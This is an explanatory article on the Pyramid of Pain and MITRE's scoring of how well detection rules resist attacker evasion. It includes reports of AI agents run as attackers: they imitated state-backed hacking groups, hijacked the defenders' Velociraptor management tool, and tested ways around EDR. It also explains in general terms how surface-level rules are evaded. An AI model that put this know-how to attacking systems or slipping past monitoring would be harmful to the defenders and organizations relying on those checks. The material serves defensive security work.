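# The Pyramid of Pain and detection rules that target attacker behavior

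## What the Pyramid of Pain ranks

The Pyramid of Pain is a diagram that ranks the traces of a computer intrusion by how hard they are for the attacker to change. It has six levels. The bottom level is file hashes, short codes that each identify one exact file. Above them are IP addresses, domain names, the marks an attack leaves on networks and machines, and the attacker's tools. The top level is tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which describe what an attacker is trying to achieve, the method, and the exact way of carrying it out. David Bianco, a security practitioner, introduced the diagram in his blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, reproduced it in its guidance, Paine and colleagues' *Indicators of Compromise* (2023).

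An indicator is any observable trace that a defender can use to recognize an attack. The pyramid is about using indicators for detection. They can also be used to identify the attacker, but an indicator that suits one purpose may not suit the other, as Bianco pointed out in a later post, *On the Misuse of Indicators*. His example was 3322.org, a Chinese service that let customers attach a domain name to a changing IP address. On most networks he had monitored, any traffic to it was at least highly suspicious, so it worked well for detection. It was nearly worthless for identifying the attacker, because probably hundreds of groups used it at once.

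Defenders use indicators first to detect attackers and then to respond to them. Suppose a firewall log shows a machine talking to an intruder's address. If the defender blocks the address, the intruder can no longer use it against that defender. Bianco calls this denial, and it depends on responding quickly. "Pain" is his word for how hard it then is for the attacker to replace what the defender took away, so an alert from any level of the pyramid causes no pain unless someone acts on it.

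Bianco wrote the post in response to Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), the security company's report of 18 February 2013 on a group of intruders usually called Comment Crew. The public argument was about Mandiant's claim that the group was a unit of the Chinese army, but Bianco cared more about how defenders used the seven technical appendices. Defenders talked at length about a list of the group's domain names, and a developer of the network monitor Bro wrote a module that searched traffic for them. Another appendix, which described the traces that more than 40 of the group's tools left on machines and networks, got far less discussion. Bianco concluded that "almost no one is using them effectively". He based this on the discussion he could see, not on a survey, and he granted that one publisher's ready-made signatures for many of the tools might partly explain why the tools got less discussion.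 He recommended taking each paragraph of a new report, asking whether it contains anything a defender could detect, and then asking where on the pyramid that thing belongs.

### The six levels

The first version of the diagram had no hash level. Bianco added it in January 2014, below IP addresses, which had been the base until then.

**Hash values.** A hash function such as MD5 or SHA-1 turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Two different files almost never share a hash, so a match is the most reliable identification a defender can get. But changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, which makes hashes the easiest indicator for an attacker to evade. The attacker can add one null byte to the end of the file, or recompile the program, and get a new hash without losing anything. Bianco thought that in many cases hashes might not be worth tracking at all.

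David Bianco put ordinary file hashes at the bottom of the pyramid. Fuzzy hashes, which tools such as ssdeep compute so that similar files get similar values, he placed four levels higher, with tools. They still match a file after minor edits, and analysts mostly use them to recognize variants of a known program. An indicator's level depends on how much effort an attacker needs to evade it, whatever the indicator is called.

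**IP addresses.** Nearly every attack needs a network connection and so exposes an address. Once a defender blocks it, the attacker moves to another by renting a server or using an anonymizing network such as Tor. Attackers may also change addresses routinely, without knowing that one was blocked. An address stored in the malware's own configuration takes a little more work to change, as Bianco (2014) acknowledged in *The Pyramid of Pain*, a set of conference slides.

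**Domain names.** A new name needs hosting and registration, usually for a fee, and in 2013 it could take a day or two to become visible across the Internet. But many providers had lax rules, and some let programs update names automatically, so Bianco set domains only one step above IP addresses. Paine and colleagues add the small difficulty of finding a convincing name that nobody has taken when an attacker wants one that resembles a real company's.

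**Network and host artifacts** are features of an attack's traffic, or traces it leaves on a computer, that distinguish it from legitimate activity, such as an odd pattern in web addresses, a registry key, or a file in an unusual place. Bianco's favorite example is the User-Agent string, with which a program identifies itself to a web server. Attackers who imitate a browser sometimes get a space or a semicolon wrong. If a defender blocks the misspelled string, the attacker has to work out what exposed the tool. The fix may be trivial, but finding the cause takes time, and Bianco considers this the first level at which the attacker notices the defender. These traces have since become easier to change. Paine and colleagues observe that some attack software, such as Cobalt Strike, lets users alter them through its settings.

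**Tools.** This level covers the software that attackers bring with them, such as password crackers and backdoors. A defender reaches it by learning to recognize a tool through so many of its traits that changing any one of them no longer helps the attacker. Bianco's slides describe a response team that met the same tool for more than a year, while the attackers easily swapped its network front end. Eventually the team noticed that the tool's distinctive keep-alive signal came from the back end, which never changed, and from then on they could detect it reliably. An attacker in this position has to find or write a replacement, test it and learn to use it. These steps take skilled human time, so AI systems that write software put pressure on this level in particular.

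At the top level, **TTPs** (tactics, techniques and procedures), the defender detects the attacker's behavior itself. In a Pass-the-Hash attack, for example, an intruder steals the stored hash of a password and logs in with it, without learning the password. Many programs can do this, but a defender who recognizes the resulting logins in Windows logs does not need to know which one the intruder ran. Bianco puts this level at the top because attackers who lose a way of working must learn another. His slides describe TTPs as the expression of the attacker's training, and if defenders take away enough of them, the attacker has to start over or give up.

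Bianco's pyramid has no key, but its width and color both carry information. He puts IP addresses at the widest part because there are so many of them. The color changes from green at the base, through yellow for artifacts and tools, to red at the tip as the trouble for the attacker increases. The widths mostly match what people collect. In January 2023, Paine and colleagues looked at AlienVault, an open community for sharing threat data, and found that the number of indicators fell with each step up the pyramid, except for domain names. They suspected the exception came from malware that generates names automatically and attackers who keep registering lookalikes as defenders seize the old ones.

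Indicators higher on the pyramid are also harder for defenders to use. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* (2015), from the company where Bianco then worked, ranks indicators both by the pain they cause the attacker and by how hard they are to collect and apply. Anyone can paste a list of hashes into a security product, but attacker behavior often becomes recognizable only after someone has reconstructed the attack. Most products did that badly in 2015, and Sqrrl sold one meant to do it well. Precision also falls with height. On the IETF's version of the diagram, hashes are the most precise indicators and TTPs the least. Bianco based the order on his experience and offered no measurements for it, and ten years later the IETF's guidance still called for research into how pain, fragility and precision trade off against one another.

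### Where the rules live

Defenders act on indicators mostly through detection rules, which are standing queries over logs that raise an alert when a record matches. These rules run in two kinds of product. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors what programs do on individual computers. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from many sources, including EDR, and searches them in one place. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, includes a typical rule from the EDR product Carbon Black. The rule looks for the Windows program wevtutil.exe running with the command that clears event logs, which intruders do to hide their tracks. Two more lines, called exclusions, prevent an alert when the command contains text from common legitimate uses.

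A detection rule can only match activity that the logs record. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, for example, records little of what happens inside a web browser, so an attack that runs entirely through a victim's browser session can look like ordinary browsing.

Products also have their own query languages, and an organization may keep its logs in several of them. Sigma is an open format that lets an analyst write a rule once and use a converter to translate it into each product's language. APNIC's *Sigma* (2021) counted over a thousand rules in the public collection, and the project's maintainers, SigmaHQ, now put the figure at more than 3,000. The rules span the pyramid. Some target a behavior regardless of the attacker, while others cover one campaign or piece of malware and are useful only for a while.

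Most rules also carry a label from ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK's tactics are the attacker's goals, such as stealing credentials or getting data out, and its techniques are ways of achieving those goals. Each technique has an identifier, such as T1070. The version that Virkud and colleagues studied had 14 tactics and 191 techniques.

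### One theft, six rules

Bianco's 2014 slides work through a single step of an intrusion, the moment when the attacker gathers stolen files and prepares to carry them off. The tactic, as he writes it, is to create encrypted RAR archives and transfer them to the point from which they will leave the network. The technique adds detail: AES encryption, files of exactly 650,000 bytes, copying over SMB, the ordinary Windows file-sharing protocol. The procedure is two commands. One runs the archiving program WinRAR with the password "qwerty" to pack a folder into vacation_photos.rar, and the other connects to a shared folder on a machine called exfil_server. (ATT&CK would call the goal alone a tactic, so Bianco's "tactic" is already close to a technique in that catalog.)

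A defender who found this in an investigation could write a rule at any level.

| Level | What the rule matches | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash values | A file with the same hash as the attacker's copy of WinRAR | Another release of WinRAR, or one added byte |
| IP addresses | A connection to the address of exfil_server | A different collecting machine |
| Domain names | A lookup of the name exfil_server | A new name for the same machine |
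| Network and host artifacts | The file name vacation_photos.rar, the password in the command, or archives of exactly 650,000 bytes | A new name, password or size |
| Tools | WinRAR packing files under a password, recognized by its code whatever its file name | 7-Zip, or a short script that does the packing |
| TTPs | Any program that reads many documents and writes large encrypted files, followed by a copy to a machine that this computer does not normally write to | Sending the files out directly in small pieces, or hiding them in backups that the organization already runs |

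The hash rule is weak here because WinRAR is a commercial program. The attacker's copy may be identical to the accounts department's, so a matching hash would not prove an attack. Bianco lists the figure of 650,000 bytes under technique, but the attacker can change it with one setting, so a rule that depends on it is an artifact rule.

The rule in the last row still works if the attacker changes the archive program, password, file name and server. To evade it, the attacker has to give up gathering files, encrypting them and copying them to another machine. But a nightly backup job also reads many documents, writes large encrypted files and copies them to another machine. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense likewise warns that, one level down, a rule aimed at a tool may resist evasion fairly well and still produce more false alarms from ordinary users and system processes. Someone will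 have to add exclusions for the backups to the rule in the last row, and an attacker could hide in each one.

### What the low levels are for

Hashes and addresses still have some use. In his slides, Bianco describes hashes as probably the least useful type of indicator, but also as by far the type that deserves the most confidence. He closes his 2013 post by telling readers to use domains and addresses if they can, while knowing how little this hurts attackers.

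The IETF's guidance makes a fuller case for using indicators that are easy to change. Attackers may not change them, and a defender who knows an indicator and doesn't block it wastes a chance to stop an attack. Some hashes also last longer than others, because attackers replace the document that lures a victim more readily than the program they install afterwards. And some attackers are less able or less inclined to change anything. The guidance gives a first-hand account of protecting public bodies against intruders who use Cobalt Strike, whose users can disguise its traffic almost at will. Analysts learned to recognize its control servers by how they answer certain requests, and collected the addresses and domains behind them. The guidance reports that the list needs constant updating but is effective for disrupting attacks. In a second case, against the state-sponsored group APT33, investigators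 circulated a set of nine hashes and email subject lines, five addresses and seven domain names. Both cases are practitioners' testimony with no count of attacks stopped, but they are enough to refute the claim that such indicators are useless.

The stronger argument for low-level indicators is that they help defenders investigate intrusions that have already happened. Once a defender has found one infected machine, the urgent task is to scope the intrusion by finding every other machine the same attacker touched. A precise match suits this task, and it works even if the attacker changes the file next week, because the logs already hold last month's hash. Defenders can run newly learned indicators against old records of domain lookups and email attachments, provided that they kept those records and the intruder did not alter them. Marc Solomon, marketing chief of a company that sells a platform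 for such work, describes the routine in SecurityWeek's *Is Scaling a Pyramid on Your Bucket List?* A defender sees an unfamiliar address in one product, uses outside intelligence to link it to a particular adversary, and then searches every other product for that adversary's other addresses.

Attackers' use of AI has weakened the pyramid's low levels as a first line of defense. *Pyramid of Pain and AI* (2026), a July opinion piece in Virtualization Review, argues that attackers can now regenerate scripts, domains and fake sign-in pages automatically, so labels that analysts attach by hand are out of date before they are useful. It still recommends keeping low-level detections while spending most of the effort on behavior.

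### What an ATT&CK label leaves open

A rule with an ATT&CK label doesn't necessarily belong at the top of the pyramid, even though ATT&CK is a catalog of techniques. Virkud and colleagues show a rule from the SIEM vendor Splunk that is labeled T1021, Remote Services, but tests for only one program, RDPWInst.exe. It matches the program's file name, or the original name stored inside the file, together with any of five command options. An intruder who gets remote access with different software won't trigger it. A rule from another vendor, Elastic, has the label for moving stolen data over an unusual protocol, but it looks for email traffic on port 26, which one malware family uses. An attacker could evade it by using port 27.

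The labels cannot separate such rules from better ones, because a single technique covers many ways of acting. MITRE's *Ingress Tool Transfer*, the catalog entry for bringing files into a victim's network, lists copy, finger, certutil and PowerShell on Windows and another seven utilities on Linux and macOS. A rule that catches only certutil gets the same label as a rule that catches them all. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, gives the example of scheduled tasks, which intruders create so that their programs run again later. Intruders can create them through PowerShell, a direct edit to the Windows registry, schtasks.exe or an XML file, and each route gives the defender different things to see. She proposes reporting how many known routes a set of rules covers, such as two of eight, instead of marking the technique with a single green square.

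Organizations do judge themselves by how many ATT&CK techniques they cover. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57 percent of security professionals used ATT&CK to evaluate their products. In the study's data, the three commercial vendors had rules for 48 to 55 percent of the techniques, or about 25 percent excluding rules the vendors rated as low or medium risk. The researchers also compared 37 malicious entities that at least two of the rule sets named, and found that vendors labeled the same behavior with different techniques.

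Placing a rule on the pyramid requires reading its conditions and asking what an attacker would have to change for them to stop matching. MITRE has since turned this question into a scoring scheme.

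## The theory: what it costs an attacker to change

MITRE's scoring builds on the pyramid's central claim, that the higher a detection sits, the more effort an attacker needs to get around it. Bianco's second post, *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013), compares the effort required of each side. Defenders need a lot of effort to gain the ability to detect behavior, but after that each new detection takes little. The attacker has to rewrite the playbook each time, "again, and again and again". Bianco gave no figures for either side, so the claim depends on his reasons for thinking that change is hard for attackers, which differ between levels of the pyramid.

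### The parts of the cost

When a defender starts blocking something an attacker relies on, the attacker has to notice and work out what gave the attack away. The attacker then has to find or build a substitute, test that it works and that the defender doesn't catch it too, and learn to use it. The substitute may also work less well than the original, for example by running more slowly or reaching fewer machines.

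Bianco's posts mention most of these burdens at different levels of the pyramid. For artifacts, the main one is noticing what was detected, and for tools, it is replacing the tool and learning the new one. For TTPs, he names only the need to "learn new behaviors", which he considers the most time-consuming thing a defender can force on an attacker. In his slides, he likewise calls retraining "probably the hardest thing you can do once, let alone continually".

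Bianco's argument is about people. A group that has broken into networks one way for years will be slow to adopt another. He did not separately argue that the behavior itself is hard to vary, and in 2013 he hardly needed to.

### Which costs AI lowers

Of the work an attacker must do to change, AI probably reduces learning the most, because whoever runs an AI agent can change how it works by changing its instructions. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tried this with five state-backed groups, including Russia's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. They turned each group's ATT&CK page into written instructions for the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and had it attack simulated networks guarded by an AI defender. In the ten runs on a company network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the real group's documented profile. Some of that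 overlap would arise anyway, since each profile lists at least 30 to 50 techniques that fit such networks. An ATT&CK label also gives little detail about the exact procedure. Still, no one had to train a crew to get that overlap. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that a model can now also coach a human novice through setting up servers, scouting a target and using Metasploit, a common attack toolkit.

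Building attack tools is also getting cheaper. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype that uses a language model to write new attack code on each run. One complete run cost about 70 cents at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices.

How much this matters depends on how much of an attacker's budget went into building tools. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), reports estimates from ten offensive security experts at Google. They estimated what it would take a Google expert of median skill to repeat thirteen major attacks since 2010, including WannaCry and SolarWinds, without AI. They gave working days and direct expenses for each of seven stages, and the researchers priced the labor at a salary of $500,000. Weaponization, the stage in which the attacker prepares the attack code, averaged 36 percent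 of the total, and reconnaissance averaged 19 percent. Installing the code on the victim's machine and then controlling it from outside together made up less than 10 percent.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it could make historically expensive stages cheap. Their survey supports this for building an attack, but it doesn't estimate the cost of changing one. The experts estimated the cost of a whole operation, and a backdoor that took months to write might take an afternoon to alter once a defender recognizes it. The averages also depend on a few cases. Without SolarWinds, the last stage's share of the cost, when the attacker steals or destroys something, drops from 17.6 to 11 percent.

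Testing mostly takes patience, so it is easy to automate. Sophos (2026), a security company, reports that one group it tracks used AI agents to try ways around EDR faster than a human developer could. In the DeepMind paper, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved only 11 of 50 hacking challenges, but it did best on avoiding discovery and attribution, at 40 percent, compared with 6 percent on exploiting vulnerabilities. That model is long out of date, so the absolute scores mean little now. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI can help attackers at several steps of an attack.

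AI helps attackers much less with noticing that they've been detected. An alert appears on the defender's screen, and the attacker may learn only that a connection dropped. Attackers can rehearse against rules they can obtain by buying the security product or reading the public Sigma collection, but they can rehearse against a rule that one organization wrote for itself only by attacking that organization. AI may even make noticing harder. In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, an undated essay for the SIEM vendor Splunk, Bianco argues that AI agents optimize for finishing the task and not for detecting manipulation, so a good decoy would fool an agent where a person would be suspicious. He presents no test of this.

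### Labor and necessity

A behavior can be hard for an attacker to change because changing it takes a lot of human work, or because the attack can't succeed without it. Ranking behaviors by either reason gives the same order as long as every attacker is human. The rankings differ when an AI does the work, because AI can greatly reduce the human work involved, but the attack still requires the same necessary steps.

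Removing the keep-alive signal that exposed the tool in Bianco's slides takes only labor. Such a tool doesn't need that particular signal, so an AI that can rewrite the program can remove it. But a backdoor controlled from outside must still receive commands somehow, no matter how it is rewritten.

An invariant is a trace that every working implementation of a technique must leave. For example, Windows keeps the credentials of logged-in users in the memory of a process called LSASS. A program that steals them from there has to read that memory, whether a person or an AI wrote the program. The program's file name and the text of the command are surface features, which an attacker can change without changing the effect. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes MITRE's method for rating how well a rule resists evasion.

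*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) offers a formal model in which the distinction would matter. The defender and the attacker each decide how much to invest in AI. A function h(a), which starts at 1 and rises with the attacker's investment a, measures how much AI helps the attacker regardless of the defenses. Another function, δ(a), measures how well the defender's investment still works. It falls as a grows, but by less with each added unit. A defender who invests more gives the attacker more reason to invest, because there is more defense to erode. The model assumes this erosion and doesn't estimate it. It also allows δ to fall arbitrarily close to zero, which fits rules that match surface features. For a rule on an invariant, δ would stop falling at some level above zero, at least for as long as the attacker keeps using the technique the rule detects.

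### Conserved features

The closest experimental work on invariants is on software that detects malicious PDF files. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017; presented at USENIX Security 2019) defines a feature as conserved if an attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the attack.

The experiments used machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples. One of these, SL2013, checks a file for 6,087 paths through its internal structure. A later version, Hidost, checks for 961. The attacker was EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps pieces of a malicious PDF, runs each variant in an isolated test environment to check that it still attacks, and repeatedly makes new variants from those that look most harmless. EvadeML evaded SL2013 on 84 percent of the 100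 test files and Hidost on 98 percent.

The usual way to harden a classifier is to simulate evasion by altering the recorded features directly, then retrain on the results. This raised the share of files on which the classifiers resisted EvadeML to 62 percent for SL2013 and 70 percent for Hidost. Tong and colleagues then barred the simulated attacker from changing the conserved features, which numbered only 8 in SL2013 and 7 in Hidost and included entries that embedded scripts need in order to run. With this constraint, SL2013 resisted EvadeML on 87 percent of the files and Hidost on all of them.

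Retraining on EvadeML's own output worked about as well against EvadeML, at 96 and 98 percent. But a different evasion program, MalGAN, evaded most of the retrained classifiers with every file, while those that took conserved features into account resisted it on all of them. Defenders who write a rule around the last attacker's changes can expect a similar result when another attacker makes different changes.

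Relying on conserved features alone would be a mistake. A version of SL2013 that did so was completely robust to EvadeML, but it missed 11 percent of malicious files when set to allow false alarms on 4 percent of harmless ones. The PDF format lets an author write the name /JavaScript in numeric codes, which PDF readers decode. PDFRate didn't decode them, so a version of it that used only conserved features caught none of the malicious files disguised this way. A version that combined conserved features with the others still resisted the attack on 98 percent of the files.

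Defenders also can't rely on statistics to find the invariants. Tong and colleagues had a standard method pick the 8 most useful features of SL2013, and only 3 of these were conserved. They point out that features that correlate strongly with malice, such as whether the file has an author, often result from attackers' laziness and are easy to change. An AI operator can take care of such details with almost no effort.

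About 14 percent of the malicious PDFs in the researchers' test data used a method of attack other than JavaScript, so a rule about scripts would have missed them, however robust it was.

### The cheapest route left open

An invariant applies to only one technique, so an attacker who knows another route to the same goal can avoid it by switching. A rule is therefore worth the amount by which it raises the cost of the attacker's cheapest route. If route i costs the attacker c(i), a set of rules is worth the lowest c(i) among the routes it leaves open minus the lowest c(i) among all routes.

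An intruder who controls one office computer and wants an administrator's password could read it from the memory of LSASS, request service tickets from the network, as any ordinary user may, and use another machine to crack the passwords that protect them, or send an administrator a link to a fake sign-in page. Using invented numbers, suppose these routes take a human attacker 10, 14 and 40 hours from start to finish, and an AI operator 1, 2 and 30 hours. The fake page is still slow for the AI because most of the time is spent waiting for the administrator to fall for it.

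| What the defender detects and blocks | Human's cheapest route | Hours added | AI's cheapest route | Hours added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Memory, 10 hours | 0 | Memory, 1 hour | 0 |
| One tool that reads LSASS memory (a human needs 3 hours to replace it, an AI half an hour) | Memory with a new tool, 13 hours | 3 | Memory with a new tool, 1.5 hours | 0.5 |
| Any program that reads LSASS memory | Tickets, 14 hours | 4 | Tickets, 2 hours | 1 |
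| Suspicious ticket requests only | Memory, 10 hours | 0 | Memory, 1 hour | 0 |
| Memory reading and ticket requests | Fake page, 40 hours | 30 | Fake page, 30 hours | 29 |

On these numbers, a perfect behavior rule for LSASS delays a human attacker only one hour more than the tool rule, because the attacker can switch to the ticket route almost as quickly. A rule for ticket requests adds no delay by itself, but it adds 26 hours if the defender already has the LSASS rule. With an AI operator, each rule alone adds an hour or less, but the two together still cause almost as much delay as they do against a human. The delay in the last row comes from waiting for a human victim, which AI doesn't shorten much in this example.

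The formula assumes that the attacker knows which routes the defender watches. An attacker who doesn't know will take the easiest route and trigger the LSASS rule, so a behavior rule can catch the first intruder even where it has little value against an informed one.

It also assumes that the defender can list the routes. In eight of the ten company-network runs by Balassone and colleagues, the attacking agents took over Velociraptor, the program the defenders used to manage and investigate their own computers, and controlled the victims' machines through it. None of the group profiles mentioned this route, so a defender who listed routes from the profiles would have missed the one the agents used most consistently.

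### Several watched steps

An intrusion takes many steps, and a defender may have rules for several of them. Bianco argues that this favors the defender, because detecting and stopping the attacker at any one step is enough to defeat the intrusion.

If a defender independently catches each of n steps with probability p, an attacker gets through all of them undetected with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.5 and n = 5, this is 0.5^5 = 0.03125, or 1 in 32. So five rules that each miss half the time would together catch about 97 percent of attempts.

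Detections at different steps are unlikely to be independent. If a computer has no EDR software, or an intruder has switched off its logging, all the rules that depend on those records fail together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all networks catch each step with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but the attacker's chance of completing all five steps undetected on a network picked at random is the average of 0.1^5 and 0.9^5, or about 30 percent. That is more than nine times the chance under independence, and nearly all of it comes from the poorly watched networks.

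Cheap retries also help the attacker. If each try has an independent 1 in 32 chance of success, 22 tries give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, and 100 tries give about 96 percent. An attacker would need 32 tries on average, or about $22 in model fees at the 70 cents a run of *Ransomware 3.0*. That prototype ran in a laboratory, though, and the fee leaves out the cost of getting into a real network. Bianco concedes that attackers succeed even if their AI fails 95 percent of the time, because their marginal cost is near zero.

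But a failed try can also teach the defender something. Bianco argues that exposure is irreversible, because a defender who detects a method once can fingerprint it, block it and share it with others. So how much retries help depends on where the attacker makes them. In the example with two kinds of network, a hundred tries against one well-watched network succeed about once in a thousand, even if the defender learns nothing from them. Spread over a hundred different networks, half of them poorly watched, they would succeed about thirty times. Easy retries mostly help attackers find weak victims, and help much less when an attacker needs to get into one particular network.

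The formula also assumes that an alert stops the attack. Bianco warns that AI agents can complete an intrusion in minutes, before a human analyst responds. So p should be the probability that a person or an automatic response acts in time. If a timely response is possible at only two of the five steps, the attacker's chance of success rises from 3 percent to 25 percent.

### Asserted costs

Published figures for the effort needed to change each level are usually asserted, not measured. Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal (2026) say in *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* that an attacker can replace a file hash in under an hour, an IP address in 24 to 48 hours and a domain name in minutes. They say network artifacts take days, host artifacts days to weeks, tools weeks and TTPs months. They use this scale to grade automatically written plans for finding intruders, but didn't measure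 any of the times.

Kabra and colleagues' scale rates domain names as easier to change than IP addresses. Bianco ranked them the other way around because registering a new domain takes money and time. Either order can be right, depending on the attacker. Someone who hides behind Tor gets a new address in moments, while someone who needs a new server has to rent it and set it up. Fast flux, one of the two methods Kabra and colleagues list for replacing a domain, keeps the domain and quickly changes the addresses behind it. The "months" they give for TTPs presumably describe people redesigning an operation. If so, the figure looks like a measurement but rests on Bianco's assumption about learning.

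*Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes judging a defense by the cost it imposes on the attacker under a fixed defender budget, in addition to how much it detects. The paper is about deception, such as fake systems that keep track of what an intruder did to them, but the standard would suit detection rules too. The paper also raises a problem for Bianco's idea that the defender's later costs are small. AI may multiply the vulnerability reports, suspicious events and summaries that defenders have to work through, while their capacity to do so remains scarce.

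### Does the top give way too?

Push Security's *How AI broke the Pyramid of Pain*, which advertises a briefing by a browser-security vendor, holds that AI has collapsed the practical value of the pyramid's lower layers but that its core logic is still sound. Bianco thinks the pyramid remains a valid way to look at AI attackers, since AI generally isn't producing fundamentally new styles of attack. An agent still has to find a way in, establish itself and move toward its target. Sophos found only limited evidence of entirely new attack types. The article in Virtualization Review also favors behavior rules, but it says AI lets attackers adopt new techniques very quickly. If that is true, the top level has lost some of the protection that Bianco claimed for it.

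The opposite view is that TTPs, at the top of the pyramid, are also becoming easier for attackers to change. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) argues that AI agents make planning and adaptation easier and reduce the need for scarce expertise, for attackers and defenders alike. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, concludes from accounts it banned that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. If Bianco ranked TTPs highest because attackers are slow to learn, then making learning easier removes much of his reason for that ranking.

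*Synthetic APTs* is weaker evidence for this view than its subtitle, "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution", may suggest, because attribution means working out who the attacker is. An agent that imitates APT28 may mislead an analyst about that, but it does so with techniques that defenders have already documented and may already have rules for. Easy imitation makes behavior a less reliable sign of which group is attacking, without making the behavior harder to detect. To evade a behavior rule, the agent would have to reach its goal by a route the rule doesn't cover, as the agents that took over Velociraptor may have done.

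The experiment's other results suggest that the routes available to the attacker mattered more than which group it imitated. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and all ten on a simulated military network failed or ended in stalemate, whichever group the agents imitated and whichever of two models defended. In earlier work by members of the same team, an AI attacker facing no defender needed about 4 hours to take over the company network completely and about 48 for the military one. The comparison covers only two networks, which may differ in more than layout, but it fits the idea that AI operators learn with little effort and still have to do whatever work the target's structure requires. The pyramid gives all TTPs the same rank, although some techniques have several easy alternatives and others have almost none.

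## Expert scoring: how MITRE rates a rule's resistance to evasion

Because the pyramid gives every TTP the same rank, it can't help a defender choose between two rules that both target behavior. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded nonprofit research group, published a finer scale, Summiting the Pyramid, in September 2023.

The method gives a rule a score such as 1K or 5U. The number, from 1 to 5, rates how hard it is for an attacker to avoid leaving the trace that the rule matches. The letter shows which part of the system records the trace, because attackers can bypass some recorders more easily than others. Together they rate robustness, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* page describes as the effort an adversary needs to evade a rule. The score doesn't cover precision, the share of a rule's matches that are malicious, or recall, the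 share of malicious events that the rule matches.

### The five levels

The Center created its levels by regrouping those in the Pyramid of Pain. It combined hashes, IP addresses, domain names and artifacts into level 1, and split tools and TTPs into two levels each.

| Level | What the rule depends on | How an attacker avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ephemeral values | File hashes, addresses, account names, a program's file name | Rename the file, add a byte, move to another server |
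| 2. Tools the attacker brings | Options and internal names that belong to the attacker's own program | Edit the program or recompile it |
| 3. Tools already present | Options and signatures of programs that were on the victim's computers before the attack | Use a different program |
| 4. Behavior core to some implementations | A trace that several ways of carrying out the technique share | Use a way that doesn't leave it |
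| 5. Behavior core to the technique | An invariant, which every implementation leaves | Use a different technique |

Level 1 includes some indicators that Bianco ranked well above the pyramid's base. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Observables Quick Search*, a lookup table of log fields, lists the User-Agent string at level 1 alongside file hashes, although Bianco put it three steps above them. The Center explains its levels by what the attacker must change, so they leave out the work of finding out what gave the attack away, which is probably the part of the attacker's work that AI reduces least.

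The original rule for detecting AdFind, a program that intruders bring with them to list the users and computers on a Windows network, requires the file name adfind.exe and one of five options, such as "trustdmp". An attacker can evade it by renaming the file, so it scores at level 1. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense raised it to level 2 by changing one field to check the original name stored inside the program file. An attacker can alter that name only by recompiling the program or editing its raw bytes.

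Programs already on the victim's computers rank higher because the attacker can't reconfigure them. An intruder who uses Windows' schtasks.exe has to use the options Microsoft gave it. But the organization's administrators use the same program with the same options, so the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Level 3* page warns that such rules will probably need further conditions. The gap between levels 2 and 3 can also be small. For a rule that checks the name stored inside a program, the *Level 3* page lists editing the file as a way to evade it, and the *Level 2* page describes much the same edit.

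At levels 4 and 5, a rule no longer depends on any particular program. An attacker can get past a level 4 rule with a substantially different implementation, but has to give up the technique to get past a level 5 rule. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Level 5* page notes that which traces belong at this level may change when a new version of ATT&CK redefines a technique. A rule's score therefore depends partly on how ATT&CK defines techniques. If ATT&CK merged scheduled tasks with Windows services, which also start programs automatically, the same traces common to all scheduled tasks would drop to level 4.

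A level 5 score also doesn't reflect how easily the attacker can switch techniques. The LSASS rule in the invented password example would score 5 but would do little by itself to delay the attacker.

### Where the signal is collected

Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode, with limited access to the machine. The kernel, the core of the operating system, manages files, memory and processes for them. To open a file, a program normally calls a wrapper function, which switches into kernel mode and passes on the request. Some sensors watch these wrapper functions. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Column U* page, attackers can write their own code to make the switch, so the wrapper never runs and those sensors record nothing. A sensor in the kernel records the request either way.

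The letters A, U and K stand for application, user mode and kernel mode, in order of increasing robustness. Application events depend on a particular program or library. For example, Windows records event 4698 when its Task Scheduler registers a new task, so an attacker who creates the task another way doesn't trigger it. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Column K* page, kernel events are usually the hardest to evade.

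Rules for network traffic use two other letters, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense added in December 2024. P stands for payload, the content of a message, and H for header, the control information sent with it. The Center's *Column H* page treats header traces as more robust because encryption can hide the payload, but most protocols send at least some of the header in readable form. For example, an intruder can create a scheduled task on another computer by sending it a remote request. Even if encryption hides the details of the task, the header still identifies a request to register one, and the network monitor Zeek can log it.

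A good letter doesn't make up for a low number. IP addresses are also in the header, but attackers change them easily. The scheme keeps the number and the letter separate, so it doesn't rank 4K against 5U. It also assumes that the logs are intact, since the Center for Threat-Informed Defense left tampering with data sources out of scope.

### Rules with several conditions

Most rules combine conditions, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* page gives the arithmetic. If R(A) is the level of condition A, then:

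- R(A AND B) = min(R(A), R(B))
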